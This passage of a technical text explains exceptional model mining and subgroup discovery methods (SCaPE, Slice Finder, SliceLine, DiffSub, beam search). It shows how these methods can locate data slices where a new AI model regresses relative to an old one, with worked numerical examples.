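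*t* = (*b*_in − *b*_out) / √(*s*_in² + *s*_out²)

Here *b*_in and *b*_out are the slopes of the lines inside and outside the slice, and each *s* is the standard error of the corresponding slope. The quality was one minus the p-value of this test, so it rose when the slopes were further apart or the estimates more precise. Group size affects the quality through the standard errors, which tend to shrink as a group grows.

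The top-ranked description was "has a driveway, no basement and at most one bathroom".

| | Houses | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the slice | 226 | price = 41,568 + 3.31 × lot size |
| Outside the slice | 320 | price = 30,723 + 8.45 × lot size |

Each extra unit of land was associated with a price $3.31 higher inside the slice and $8.45 higher outside it. Some other slices had a larger difference in slope, but this one scored higher because it contained many houses. Ordinary subgroup discovery with price as the target could have found groups of cheap or expensive houses, but not a group whose prices depended less on land.

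The researchers also searched for slices with an unusual correlation between lot size and price. In the best slice, which contained 35 houses, the correlation was −0.090, compared with 0.549 among the other 511.

| Conditions | Houses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 0.536 |
| At least two bathrooms | 144 | 0.564 |
| Recreation room | 97 | 0.375 |
| At least two bathrooms and a recreation room | 38 | 0.129 |
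| The same, plus a driveway | 35 | −0.090 |

On its own, the bathroom condition slightly raises the correlation, so an analyst who checked one column at a time would have had no reason to pursue it. When it is combined with the recreation room condition, the correlation drops sharply. The driveway condition is less convincing because it removes only three houses, and those three account for the correlation's change from positive to negative. The slope inside the final slice does not differ significantly from zero, so price seems to have been unrelated to lot size in this group, rather than lower for larger lots.

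### What to compare a slice with

Leman and colleagues compare each slice with the items outside it. Duivesteijn considers comparing it with the full data set instead. For averages, the choice hardly matters when the slice is small. For example, the new model's error rate on Portuguese legal questions is 8.0 points above its overall rate and 8.3 points above its rate on the remaining questions.

When the model is a fitted line, a slice can look exceptional compared with the full data but ordinary compared with the remaining points. In Duivesteijn's example with six data points, the line through the slice and the line through the remaining points both have a slope of 1, but the line through all six has a slope of −1 because one group lies below and to the right of the other. Duivesteijn prefers to compare with the full data when there is no other reason to choose, because the aim is to find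 departures from the norm rather than to split the data into two contrasting parts. This also saves computing time, since the algorithm fits the comparison model only once.

In his general framework, the user chooses the target model and the quality measure. Subgroup discovery is the special case with one target, so a search that uses only the mean score difference still counts as exceptional model mining.

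### Examining a classifier without correct answers

A *classifier* is a model that assigns inputs to categories. In the *classification model class*, which also dates from the 2008 paper, the target model is itself a small classifier, and the algorithm fits a new one in each slice. One of Leman and colleagues' examples used data on 63 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The target model was a *logistic regression* that predicted whether a patient would relapse or die from the patient's age at diagnosis:

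log(odds of relapse or death) = *a* + *b* × age

The search found 33 patients with particular activity levels in two genes. Among them, the odds of relapse or death rose by 44% for each additional 100 days of age, while among the other 30 patients the odds fell by 8%.

Duivesteijn and Thaele (2014) point out in *Understanding Where Your Classifier Does (Not) Work* that this approach studies a classifier's behaviour without a *ground truth*, a column of correct answers to check it against. Suppose the target columns hold applicants' incomes and an AI model's decisions on their loan applications. A search might find a slice where a higher income lowers the chance of approval, which would be worth investigating. But the search could not establish that the decisions were wrong, and it could not use income to describe the slice, because income is a target.

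Another version looks for slices where the outcome is easy to predict. On the same patients, it returned a slice of 16 with high activity in one gene, none of whom had relapsed or died. Duivesteijn suggests that a classifier's developers could treat this part of the problem as essentially solved and concentrate on the remaining patients. The evidence for that is weak, because the algorithm could have found such a slice by chance. All 16 came from a group of 49 patients with the same values on the target model's two input variables, and about ten of the 49 had relapsed or died. A random draw of 16 from the 49 would include none of those ten about once in 90 draws, and the algorithm could choose among cut-offs on more than 300 genes.

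### SCaPE: checking a classifier's ranking

Duivesteijn and Thaele's own method, SCaPE (Soft Classifier Performance Evaluation), does use correct answers. A *soft classifier* gives each item a number instead of a yes or no, with a higher number meaning greater confidence in "yes". SCaPE uses that number and the correct answer as its two targets, and checks whether the number ranks items whose correct answer is "yes" above those whose correct answer is "no".

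Its measure is the *average ranking loss*. Each "yes" item gets one penalty point for every "no" item with a higher number, and half a point for every "no" item with the same number. The loss is the average penalty over the "yes" items. The table shows the calculation for a spam filter on five invented messages.

| Message | Language | Spam? | Filter's number | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
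| B | Portuguese | No | 0.7 | – |
| C | Portuguese | Yes | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | English | Yes | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| E | English | No | 0.3 | – |

Message C ranks below B, so it gets a penalty of 1. Message D also ranks below B and ties with E, so its penalty is 1.5. The loss for all five messages is therefore (0 + 1 + 1.5) / 3, or 0.83.

SCaPE scores a slice by calculating the loss on only the items inside it and subtracting the overall loss. The Portuguese messages have a loss of 1, so their quality is +0.17, meaning the filter ranks them worse than usual. Among the English messages, A has no penalty and D has only a half point, for its tie with E, so their loss is 0.25 and their quality is −0.58.

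Duivesteijn and Thaele developed SCaPE for FACT, a telescope that records the faint light produced when gamma rays or protons from space hit the atmosphere. Astronomers want the gamma rays, but protons are at least a thousand times more common, so a classifier has to separate them. Nobody can confirm which particle caused a real flash, so the researchers simulated flashes, for which they knew the answer, and searched for slices of the data that the classifier ranked badly. They defined each slice by one condition and required it to contain at least 1% of the data.

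The loss over the full data set was 1,447. In the three worst slices it was between 1,115 and 1,295 higher, while in the next slice it was only 101 higher. The descriptions of all three slices mentioned light that did not point back to the astronomical source being observed. In the simulation, all gamma rays came from the source while protons came from every direction, so the classifier had learned to treat a flash from elsewhere as a proton. The slices with the largest and third-largest losses also contained very few gamma rays, so their losses are averages over few cases.

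The researchers also tested SCaPE on nine public data sets with a simple classifier. In one, the classifier had to sort 8,124 records of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its loss was 0.46 overall but 15.0 for mushrooms without an odour. Earlier studies of the data had linked odourless mushrooms to both categories, so they are a plausible weak spot for the classifier.

The average ranking loss can miss small weak spots because it counts the "no" items ranked above a "yes" item, rather than taking them as a share of all "no" items. Suppose a data set has 5,000 "no" items, and a "yes" item ranks below 2% of them on average, so the loss is 100. If a slice has 200 "no" items and its "yes" items rank below 20% of them on average, the loss is only 40. Measured by share, the classifier is ten times worse in the slice, but SCaPE would list the slice as a place where the classifier does well.

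A slice with a positive quality is still a real weak spot in the data at hand, since it can't have more "no" items than the full data set. A negative quality is much weaker evidence that the classifier does unusually well on a slice, because a small slice can easily have a loss of zero. In seven of the eight data sets where the classifier made ranking mistakes, the slice that SCaPE ranked best had a loss of exactly zero. In a data set of tic-tac-toe positions, SCaPE found no slice with a loss above the overall figure. The researchers concluded that the errors were spread evenly, but the size effect could also explain that result.

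Dividing the loss by the number of "no" items removes the problem. The result is the share of yes–no pairs in the wrong order, which equals one minus the AUC, a standard measure that *SubROC* (2025) uses to score slices.

### Conformalized exceptional model mining

SCaPE works only for yes-or-no questions. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that choose among many categories or predict a number. The method searches for slices where a model is unusually certain or uncertain, using *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers.

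The method needs a calibration set, which is a set of items with known answers. For each item, the researchers record the probability that the model gave to the correct category. They find a threshold that these probabilities reach in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. For a new item, the prediction set contains every category whose probability reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 15% and the model gives four categories probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. If the new items resemble the calibration items, about 90% of the sets will contain the correct answer.

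The target is the size of the set, and a larger set means less certainty. When the model predicts a number, it gives a range instead of a set, and the target is the range's width. The quality of a slice is the overall average size or width minus the slice's average, so a positive value means the model is more certain than usual on that slice. This measure doesn't account for the number of items in a slice, so the researchers set a minimum number instead.

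They trained a small neural network on each of seven public data sets and searched for slices with two conditions. The table gives the average set sizes for the four data sets with categories.

| Data set | All items | Most certain slice | Most uncertain slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Popularity of news articles | 8.4 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Helena (anonymised, 100 categories) | 33.3 | 3.3 | 51.1 |
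| Forest cover type | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

Predictions were most uncertain, for example, for wines high in both sulphates and total sulphur dioxide. In the least certain group of news articles, the prediction sets contained every possible category. For house prices in California, the predicted range was about $279,000 wide on average, but about $397,000 in districts with high incomes and old houses.

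A model that is confidently wrong about a topic produces small sets for it. Slices with small sets are therefore not always places where the model performs well, although Du and colleagues describe them that way. The 90% figure does not rule this out, because it is an average over all items, and the sets for one slice can contain the correct answer much less often. Du and colleagues note that common ways of building prediction sets include the correct answer too rarely for hard groups. A developer who has the correct answers should therefore search the scores directly. Set size is more useful for inputs without known answers, such as recent customer questions, because only the calibration set needs known answers.

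### What the search adds to a list of errors

A developer could instead read the new model's 2,700 wrong answers, or use a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. Either approach can reveal a pattern, but neither accounts for how often the model gets the same kind of question right. If a third of all questions are about billing, a large cluster of billing errors may only reflect the number of billing questions. Subgroup discovery also uses the correct answers, so it can distinguish a common topic from one with a high error rate.

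Clusters also come without a description. Someone has to inspect each one and guess what its members share, and the guess may not fit them all. In exceptional model mining, the description defines the slice, so a developer can collect new questions that match it and test the model on those.

Decision trees, which repeatedly split data on one condition, produce readable groups, but they place each item in exactly one final group and choose splits to fit the data well overall. Duivesteijn notes that two unrelated exceptions can fall into the same group if they affect the target in similar ways. Exceptional model mining evaluates each slice separately, and slices may overlap. For example, a long legal question in Portuguese can belong to both a slice of legal questions in Portuguese and a slice of long questions.

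Allowing descriptions to overlap can lead to repetition. Du and colleagues' three most certain slices for forest cover shared the same limit on midday shade and differed only slightly in their limits on the distance to past fires. All three had the same quality, so the list effectively contained one finding. Lavrač and colleagues reduce repetition by lowering the weight of target cases that earlier descriptions already cover. In one version, a case counts fully at first, half after one description has covered it, and a third after two, so later descriptions can still include it but gain less from doing so.

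Developers can choose any target model, so they can search for patterns that an error rate doesn't capture. For example, a developer could fit a line that predicts an AI model's score from prompt length, then search for slices where the score falls unusually fast as prompts get longer. The average score in such a slice might look normal if most of its prompts were short. The target model should be simple, however, because the algorithm has to fit it to every slice it considers.

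The main requirement is a good set of descriptors. If the relevant descriptor is missing, the search may describe a problem through a correlated one instead. For instance, trouble with sarcastic messages might appear as trouble with short messages that contain exclamation marks. The descriptors should also be available for future inputs. One of the lower-ranked FACT slices depended on the energy assigned to the particle in the simulation, which is not available for a real flash.

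Even an accurate description doesn't explain why a slice is exceptional. Leman and colleagues suggested that their 35 houses belonged to an expensive part of the market where location and facilities mattered more than land, but they called this interpretation tentative. In the telescope example, the explanation came from knowledge of how the simulation worked, and the table didn't contain that information.

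## Scoring a slice by the difference between two models

SCaPE and most related methods look for slices where one model does unusually badly. A developer looking for behavioural regressions needs slices where the new model does worse than the old one. To find them, the developer can run the search on the new model's loss minus the old model's, but also has to change what each slice is compared with.

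### Why two separate searches are not enough

A developer could search each model's results separately and compare the two lists of groups found. Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa (2021), in *Beyond Average Performance*, compare classifiers this way. Their method finds groups in which a classifier's mix of correct answers and errors differs from its usual mix. In data on types of glass, a random forest misclassified three of the four cases in one group, and a naive Bayes classifier misclassified all five in another. Because the groups differ, these results don't show which classifier does better on either group.

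Separate searches can also miss a slice that goes from good to ordinary. In *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues compared a small and a large version of the speech model wav2vec 2.0. On one set of voice commands, accuracy on short requests to remove something fell from 92.6% with the small version to 82.9% with the large one. The large version's overall accuracy was 85.6%, so this slice would look only slightly weak in a search of that version's results alone.

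Koudounas and colleagues therefore distinguish two quantities. A slice's *divergence* is one model's performance on the slice minus the same model's performance on all the data. The *cross-model gap* is another name for the slice's score difference.

### Turning two losses into one

A slice-finding algorithm needs one number for each item. For a single model, this is usually the *loss*, which is higher for worse answers. To compare two models, Chung and colleagues propose subtracting the first model's loss from the second's and treating the difference as the loss of a single model.

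With right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. The loss difference is +1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 for every other item. This is the score difference with its sign reversed, so an algorithm that searches for slices with high loss will, if given the loss difference instead, search for slices with more negative than positive flips. The same subtraction works for ratings, refusals or any other score, as long as both models' answers are scored the same way.

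A related approach, from *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023), trains a model to predict where two classifiers disagree and expresses the result as readable rules. It doesn't require known correct answers, so a developer could use it on ungraded customer questions. But disagreements include improvements. In the invented customer-assistant test, 900 of the 1,500 flips are positive, so the rules could mostly describe questions on which the new model is better.

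### How Slice Finder defines a problematic slice

Chung and colleagues' own system, Slice Finder, looks for the weak slices of a single model. It compares the average loss in a slice with the average loss in the slice's *counterpart*, which is all the remaining data. A slice is *problematic* if it meets three conditions:

- Its average loss is higher than its counterpart's by a statistically significant amount.
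- The *effect size* of the difference is at least a threshold that the user sets.
- No description using only some of the slice's conditions already meets the other two requirements.

Slice Finder ranks problematic slices by fewest conditions, then by largest size, then by greatest effect size. It adjusts its significance tests for the number of slices it checks.

The effect size expresses the difference in standard deviations:

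effect size = √2 × (*L*_in − *L*_out) / √(*σ*_in² + *σ*_out²)

Here *L* is the average loss and *σ* is the standard deviation of the losses, inside and outside the slice. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Statistical significance alone is not enough, because in a large data set even a trivial difference can be significant.

A slice's effect size depends heavily on the counterpart it is compared with. In Chung and colleagues' census data, the classifier's average loss is 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations, but the effect size is larger for men, at 0.28 compared with 0.18. This is because the average loss is only 0.22 for women, the counterpart of men, and about 0.33 for everyone outside the professional occupations.

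Slice Finder's definition can be applied to the loss differences in the customer-assistant test. The average loss difference is +0.100 for legal questions in Portuguese and −0.035 for the other 9,600 questions. The standard deviations are 0.436 and 0.383, which gives an effect size of 0.33. The gap between the two averages is highly significant, at about six standard errors. But Chung and colleagues used an effect-size threshold of 0.4 in experiments on census and credit-card data, and with that threshold Slice Finder would not report this slice.

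The effect size can also rank equal losses differently. Suppose two slices each lose ten points. In one, 12% of items are negative flips and 2% are positive. In the other, 30% are negative and 20% are positive. The effect size is about 0.36 for the first slice and 0.24 for the second, because the loss differences vary more in the second. The effect size may be useful for finding consistent changes, but it is a poor measure of harm because users lose the same number of correct answers in both slices.

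### Exceptional does not mean regressed

Chung and colleagues write that comparing two models does not fundamentally change the problem. That is true of the calculation, but not of the comparison with the rest of the data. A single model's loss has no natural dividing line between good and bad, so the average is a reasonable reference. A loss difference has a natural dividing line at zero, where the two models do equally well. A slice whose expected loss difference is above zero is therefore a behavioural regression, whatever happens in the rest of the data.

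Suppose the customer-assistant test includes 2,000 questions about deliveries. The new model gets 100 of them wrong that the old model got right, and 104 right that the old model got wrong. The score difference is +0.2 points, so the new model does about as well as the old one. Because it gains 3.0 points overall, however, the delivery questions look unusual. The weighted relative accuracy of the drop, meaning the slice's share of items times its shortfall from the average, is:

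- delivery questions: 0.20 × (0.030 − 0.002) = 0.0056
- legal questions in Portuguese: 0.04 × (0.030 + 0.100) = 0.0052

A search with this measure ranks the delivery questions above the real regression. Measuring from zero instead gives the legal questions in Portuguese a score of 0.04 × 0.100 = 0.0040 and the delivery questions a score of 0.20 × (−0.002) = −0.0004.

A significance test against the counterpart doesn't reveal the mistake. The delivery questions improved by 3.5 points less than the other 8,000 questions, a gap of more than four standard errors. The test correctly detects this gap, but it doesn't show whether the delivery questions got worse. Their effect size is only 0.10, so a threshold of 0.2 would remove them while keeping the real regression. This works here only by luck, because if the new model had gained much more on the other questions, the delivery questions would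 pass the threshold without any change in their own results.

Comparing with the average can also hide regressions when a new model is worse overall. If every slice loses three points, none is exceptional, although all are regressions. Koudounas and colleagues found something close to this when they compared the two versions of wav2vec 2.0 on recognising emotions in speech. The large version's accuracy was 3.5 points lower overall, and 86% of the slices they examined got worse. A slice that lost 3.5 points would not be exceptional because its loss would match the average.

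On a speech transcription test, the large version did better on 99% of slices. The largest increase in any slice's word error rate was 0.46 points, which was far from significant. A search against the average would still have listed "worst" slices, nearly all of which had just improved less than others.

A third data set, of spoken commands for home devices, resembles the customer-assistant test. Overall accuracy rose from 91.7% with the small version of the model to 93.2% with the large one, but 32% of the slices got worse. Accuracy fell most on commands to activate something, spoken slowly by men, from 96.8% to 75.8%. Those percentages and the slice's reported share of the data imply 124 recordings, of which the small version got 120 right and the large version 94. The slices overlap, so the 32% is not the share of recordings affected. The two versions differ in size and were not successive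 releases, but a company that replaced the small one with the large one would have had this regression.

Filtering out slices with a positive score difference after the search is only a partial fix. If the algorithm keeps its best 20 slices and all of them improved, but less than the rest of the data, the filter leaves an empty list, and the search has already discarded any real regressions. Slice Finder's rule against redundant conditions can also hide regressions. If a broad slice such as "legal questions" counts as problematic because it gained less than the rest, Slice Finder reports it and doesn't go on to the narrower slice within it that lost ten points.

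The average is still the right reference if the company wants to know which customers get little in return for a new model that costs more to run. The delivery questions would then be a useful answer.

### A quality measure that starts from zero

The developer can replace the average with zero in the quality measure and leave the rest of the search as it is. A suitable measure is:

quality = *w*^α × (−*d* − *t*)

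Here *w* is the slice's share of all items and *d* is its score difference, which is negative for a slice that got worse. The tolerance *t* is the largest drop the developer will ignore. The exponent α sets how much the slice's size counts, as in the measures for a single model. A positive quality means the score fell by more than the tolerance.

With an exponent of 1 and no tolerance, the quality has a simple meaning. If *n* is the number of items in the slice and *N* the number in the whole test, then:

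quality = (*n* / *N*) × (negative flips − positive flips) / *n* = (negative flips − positive flips) / *N*

The slice size cancels out, leaving the net number of correct answers lost divided by the number of questions in the whole test. For the legal questions in Portuguese, this is (60 − 20) / 10,000 = 0.004, a net loss of 40 correct answers.

The tolerance is for large slices on which the score falls by a trivial amount. The third invented slice in the table, for example, contains 5,000 short questions on which the new model scores 0.9 points lower than the old one.

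| Slice | Items | Score difference, in points | Quality against the average | Quality against zero | Quality with a one-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions in Portuguese | 400 | −10.0 | 0.0052 | 0.0040 | **0.0036** |
| Delivery questions | 2,000 | +0.2 | 0.0056 | −0.0004 | −0.0024 |
| Short questions | 5,000 | −0.9 | **0.0195** | **0.0045** | −0.0005 |

Without a tolerance, the short questions rank first because they account for 45 lost answers, five more than the legal questions in Portuguese. A tolerance of one point removes the short questions. Whether that is right depends on the product, since 45 lost answers may matter to the company even if they are spread over many questions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also sets thresholds for both size and harm, but for a single model whose data change over time. Its method tests for "unacceptably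 worse performance in any meaningfully large subgroup".

The exponent affects how precisely the search describes a regression. Suppose 250 of the 400 legal questions in Portuguese quote a contract, and these account for 38 of the 40 lost answers. With an exponent of 1, the broader slice scores higher, because 40 is more than 38. At this exponent, adding a condition raises the quality only if the new model does better than the old one on the items that the condition removes. With an exponent of 0.5, the broader slice scores √0.04 × 0.100, or 0.020, and the narrower one scores √0.025 × 0.152, or 0.024, so the contract questions rank higher. A developer can use an exponent of 1 to estimate the total loss and a lower one to locate its source.

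Some measures designed for a single model give nonsense when applied to loss differences. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, score a slice as follows:

score = *a* × (average error in the slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − *a*) × (*N* / *n* − 1)

The weight *a* sets how much error matters relative to size. The formula is designed for errors that are never negative. In the customer-assistant test, the average loss difference is −0.03, because the new model is better overall. Dividing by this negative average reverses the ranking. With *a* set to 0.95, the legal questions in Portuguese score −5.3, while a slice of the same size that gained ten points scores +1.0. SliceLine would list the greatest improvements as the worst problems. If the two models had equal accuracy overall, the formula would divide by zero.

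A developer can avoid negative errors by counting each negative flip as 1 and everything else as 0. The legal questions in Portuguese then score +0.2. But this leaves out positive flips, so a slice with 15% negative flips and 25% positive ones would get the same score, even though its accuracy rose by ten points. The search therefore finds slices where many correct answers became wrong, and the developer has to check which of those slices are regressions.

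### Weighting by severity and by real traffic

Counting lost answers treats all mistakes as equally bad, which can be misleading. In one of Torgo and colleagues' examples, a classifier labelled 675 breast tumours as benign or malignant and made 16 errors. Only four of these were among the 426 tumours with the lowest value on one measure of the cell nuclei, an error rate of 0.9% compared with 4.8% for the rest. But in three of those four errors, the classifier labelled a malignant tumour benign, and it made no such errors among the rest. If missing a cancer counts as ten ordinary errors, the weighted error rate in this group rises to 7.3%, while the rate for the rest stays at 4.8%.

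The developer can assign a penalty to each answer and subtract the old model's penalty from the new model's. This is better than weighting each flip between right and wrong by the question's importance, because two wrong answers can differ in severity. Suppose the old model says it doesn't know a legal deadline, and the new one confidently gives the wrong date. Right-or-wrong grading records no change because both models failed. If the first failure gets a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 5, the difference is 4.

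The choice of score affects which slices a search finds. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, a 2026 paper on models that predict patients' risk, found that the groups its method selected depended on the performance measure, although a few characteristics such as age appeared repeatedly. The developer should therefore decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before the search. Large weights also make the results noisier, because a few heavily weighted mistakes can decide a slice's rank.

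A kind of question may also make up a different share of the test set than of real use. Legal questions in Portuguese make up 4% of the invented test. If they were only 0.5% of customers' questions, a ten-point drop would mean five fewer correct answers per 10,000 real questions, instead of 40. If they were 12%, it would mean 120 fewer. To correct for this, the developer can weight each item by its kind's share of real traffic divided by that kind's share of the test set, which is 0.125 in the first case and 3 in the second. The weights change how much the slice contributes to the total, but the drop within the slice is still ten points.

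Weighting by traffic moves rare kinds of question down the list, including ones where errors are dangerous. A company that cares about medical emergencies would also need to give errors on those questions a high severity weight, or run a separate search with a low size exponent.

### What pairing adds

The score differences so far come from giving both models the same questions. A developer could instead give each model its own random sample of questions and subtract the average scores within each slice. This would estimate the same difference, but less precisely.

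Miller gives the variances of the two estimates, where *n* is the number of questions per model:

separate samples: [variance(old) + variance(new)] / *n*

same items: [variance(old) + variance(new) − 2 × covariance(old, new)] / *n*

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to score high or low on the same questions. Giving both models the same questions removes the noise that arises when one happens to receive harder ones. In Miller's example, the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. By these formulas, pairing halves the variance of the difference, although Miller's paper reports a reduction of a third.

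The saving is slightly larger for the legal questions in Portuguese. The models' accuracies are 75% and 65%, so the variances are 0.1875 and 0.2275. Both models are right on the same 60% of the questions, so the covariance is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.65, or 0.1125. The ten-point drop has a standard error of 3.2 points with separate samples of 400 questions, and 2.2 points when both models answer the same 400. Separate samples would need about 870 questions per model from this slice to match that precision. The saving matters more for slices than for the whole test, since a narrow slice may contain only a few dozen items.

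Pairing helps less when the two models' results are only weakly correlated. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured the benefit by testing image classifiers on clean and altered versions of the same pictures. The paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance for digital corruptions, but 87% of it for one set of harder real-world changes. The paper varied the input rather than the model, but the formula is the same.

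Pairing can also make little difference when the old model is nearly perfect. Koudounas and colleagues gave both speech models the same recordings but compared the results with Welch's *t*-test, which treats them as separate samples. For the slice that fell from 120 correct recordings to 94, they report a *t* value of 4.9. A paired test would give a value between 4.9 and 5.7, depending on how many of the small version's four errors the large version corrected. Both tests lead to the same conclusion here, but the choice could matter for a smaller drop.

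Pairing also identifies the items where one model succeeded and the other failed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies a result, published by the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947, that only these items are relevant to deciding whether the two accuracies differ. For the legal questions in Portuguese, they are the 60 negative and 20 positive flips. The other 320 questions affect the size of the drop in percentage points but not its direction.

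### DiffSub: comparing two groups inside a slice

*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) introduces DiffSub, a method that looks for a slice in which some outcome differs strongly between two groups, such as men and women or treated and untreated patients. It compares the groups directly, without using the average over all the data. In records of hospital patients with COVID-19, DiffSub found a slice of people with diabetes in which far more men than women died. Overall mortality in this slice was not high, so an ordinary subgroup search would probably have missed it.

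To use DiffSub on two AI models, a developer can enter each item twice, once with the old model's score and once with the new model's. The two models then take the place of men and women. DiffSub looks for the slice with the highest value of:

generality × exceptionality − λ × covariate dependence

*Generality* measures size by taking the share of each group that falls inside the slice and raising the geometric mean of the two shares to the power γ. When both models receive the same items, both shares equal *w* and generality is *w*^γ, so γ has the same effect as the exponent α. In Xu and Vreeken's tests, DiffSub worked best with γ between 0.1 and 0.3. Such values put little weight on size, and at γ = 0.1 a slice with 4% of the items keeps 72% of its exceptionality.

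*Exceptionality* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' outcomes, a measure of how different two distributions are that is zero when they are identical. DiffSub's baseline is therefore no difference between the groups, as it should be in a search for regressions. But the divergence doesn't distinguish a fall in accuracy from a rise, so a change from 75% to 65% and a change from 65% to 75% both give 0.006. It also depends on the starting accuracy. A fall from 95% to 85% gives 0.014, more than twice the value for the fall from 75% to 65%, although both are falls of 10 percentage points.

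Xu and Vreeken's only comparison of two AI models shows why the direction of the difference matters. They trained two classifiers on the Adult census data to predict whether people had a high income. One used logistic regression, which adds up the weighted effects of a person's characteristics, and the other used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. DiffSub found a slice of people without a PhD whose capital gains were between $2,609 and $95,725. Logistic regression misclassified 20% of these people and gradient boosting 3%. About two-thirds of the people in the slice had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole data set.

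Replacing gradient boosting with logistic regression would cause a 17-point regression on this slice, and the opposite replacement would bring a 17-point gain. DiffSub would give the slice the same score in both cases, so a developer looking for regressions would have to discard slices where the new model did better, or use a signed measure such as the one above.

### What DiffSub's tests show

Xu and Vreeken tested whether DiffSub could recover a slice they had planted in artificial data. Each data set had 2,000 rows. The planted slice contained 30% of them and depended on two randomly chosen attributes. The outcomes of the two groups differed by 1 unit outside the slice and by 1.5 to 4 units inside it. The researchers scored each method by how well the slice it returned matched the planted one.

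They did this in three settings. In the first, rows were assigned to groups at random, as in a randomised trial. In the second, a row's attributes influenced its group, and in the third, the group influenced the attributes. DiffSub did well in all three and improved as the planted difference grew. A decision-tree method designed for randomised trials did well in that setting but poorly in the others. Two ordinary subgroup searches failed in all three settings.

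That failure is weak evidence about how an ordinary search would perform on two AI models tested on the same items. In the artificial data, each row belonged to only one group, so nobody could subtract one outcome from the other, and the ordinary searches used the outcomes themselves. With two models, every item has both scores, so a developer can run an ordinary search on the differences. The planted slices also differed from the rest only in the size of the gap, which always ran in the same direction. The tests therefore don't show how well DiffSub would find a slice that got worse while everything else improved.

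### Which causal terms matter with identical inputs

The last part of DiffSub's objective, *covariate dependence*, is meant to prevent false explanations. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to older patients. Even within a slice, the treated patients may do worse because they are older. DiffSub measures how much the outcome still depends on the recorded attributes within the slice, separately for treated and untreated patients, and subtracts a penalty scaled by the constant λ. If nothing in the slice except the treatment affects the outcome, a difference in age can't explain the gap between the groups.

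This problem cannot arise when both models answer the same items, because neither model gets easier questions. Xu and Vreeken treat the randomised trial as a special case for the same reason. In such a trial, the difference within any slice is already the treatment effect, however large the covariate dependence. Testing both models on the same items balances the attributes exactly, whereas a randomised trial balances them only on average. It also guarantees that every kind of case occurs in both groups, which DiffSub requires.

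A developer can therefore set λ to zero. DiffSub performed well on Xu and Vreeken's artificial data with any λ from 0 to 0.5, which suggests that dropping the penalty does little harm. But removing it raised the error in the estimated treatment effects from 1.73 to 3.77 on a benchmark that is based on a study of infant health and imitates a study without random assignment. A company that compared its models on separate live traffic would be closer to this situation and would have reason to keep the penalty.

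With identical inputs, the penalty can even be counterproductive. Suppose a slice contains easy questions, where accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, and hard ones, where it falls from 55% to 45%. The regression is ten points throughout, but accuracy depends strongly on difficulty under both models. DiffSub would penalise the slice for this dependence and might rank a slice with a smaller drop above it.

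Xu and Vreeken warn against describing slices with attributes that the treatment can change. This warning still applies to AI models, where it rules out anything measured from the answers, such as their length. Even descriptors taken from the inputs alone support only a limited causal claim. If the grading and settings were the same, replacing the model caused the drop on the legal questions in Portuguese, apart from sampling noise. That doesn't establish that the law or the language was the reason, because those questions may also be longer, older or more likely to quote a contract.

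## Searching the possible slices

Once the developer has a quality measure, they need an algorithm to select which slices to score. Suppose every item has 20 attributes with five possible values each, and a description can have up to three conditions on different attributes.

| Conditions | Choices of attributes | Choices of values | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 190 | 25 | 4,750 |
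| 3 | 1,140 | 125 | 142,500 |
| Total | | | 147,350 |

A computer can score all of these slices, because both models have already answered every item and the search only adds up stored score differences. But allowing a fourth condition raises the number of slices to about 3.2 million.

Many of those slices are too small to be useful. In a test of 10,000 items, a slice with three conditions contains 80 items on average, and a slice with four contains 16. *HiBug2* (2025), a system that looks for the weak slices of a single AI model, builds descriptions one condition at a time and drops any slice with too few items. Dropping these slices is safe because an extra condition can only remove items, so every narrower slice would also be too small.

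An algorithm can't drop low-quality slices in the same way. Grosskreutz, Rüping and Wrobel point out in *Tight Optimistic Estimates for Fast Subgroup Discovery* that two conditions that each select an uninteresting slice can select an interesting one when combined.

Numerical attributes such as prompt length must first be divided into ranges, because few prompts have exactly the same length. Developers usually choose ranges of equal width or with equal numbers of items. If the new model does worse on prompts of 150 to 250 words and a boundary falls at 200, each range contains only part of the problem. *Flexibly Mining Better Subgroups* (Nguyen and Vreeken, 2015) instead starts with many narrow ranges and merges neighbours to maximise the average quality of the resulting ranges. This improved slice quality by up to 25 times.

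### Beam search

*Beam search* saves time by extending only the most promising slices. *Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) calls it arguably the most common shortcut in the field. The algorithm scores every slice defined by one condition and keeps the best few, say ten. It adds each possible second condition to those ten, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until it reaches the maximum number of conditions. With 20 attributes of five values each and a maximum of three conditions, it scores at most 100 + 950 + 900 = 1,950 slices, or 1.3% of the total.

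Beam search can miss a regression whose individual conditions look harmless. In the customer-assistant test, the new model gained about 17 correct answers each on legal questions and Portuguese questions, even though it lost 40 on Portuguese legal questions. With quality measured from zero and a size exponent of 1, law and Portuguese each have a quality of −0.0017. A slice of 50 questions that gained two correct answers has a quality of −0.0002, so it ranks higher. Ten such slices would fill the beam, and the algorithm would never combine law with Portuguese.

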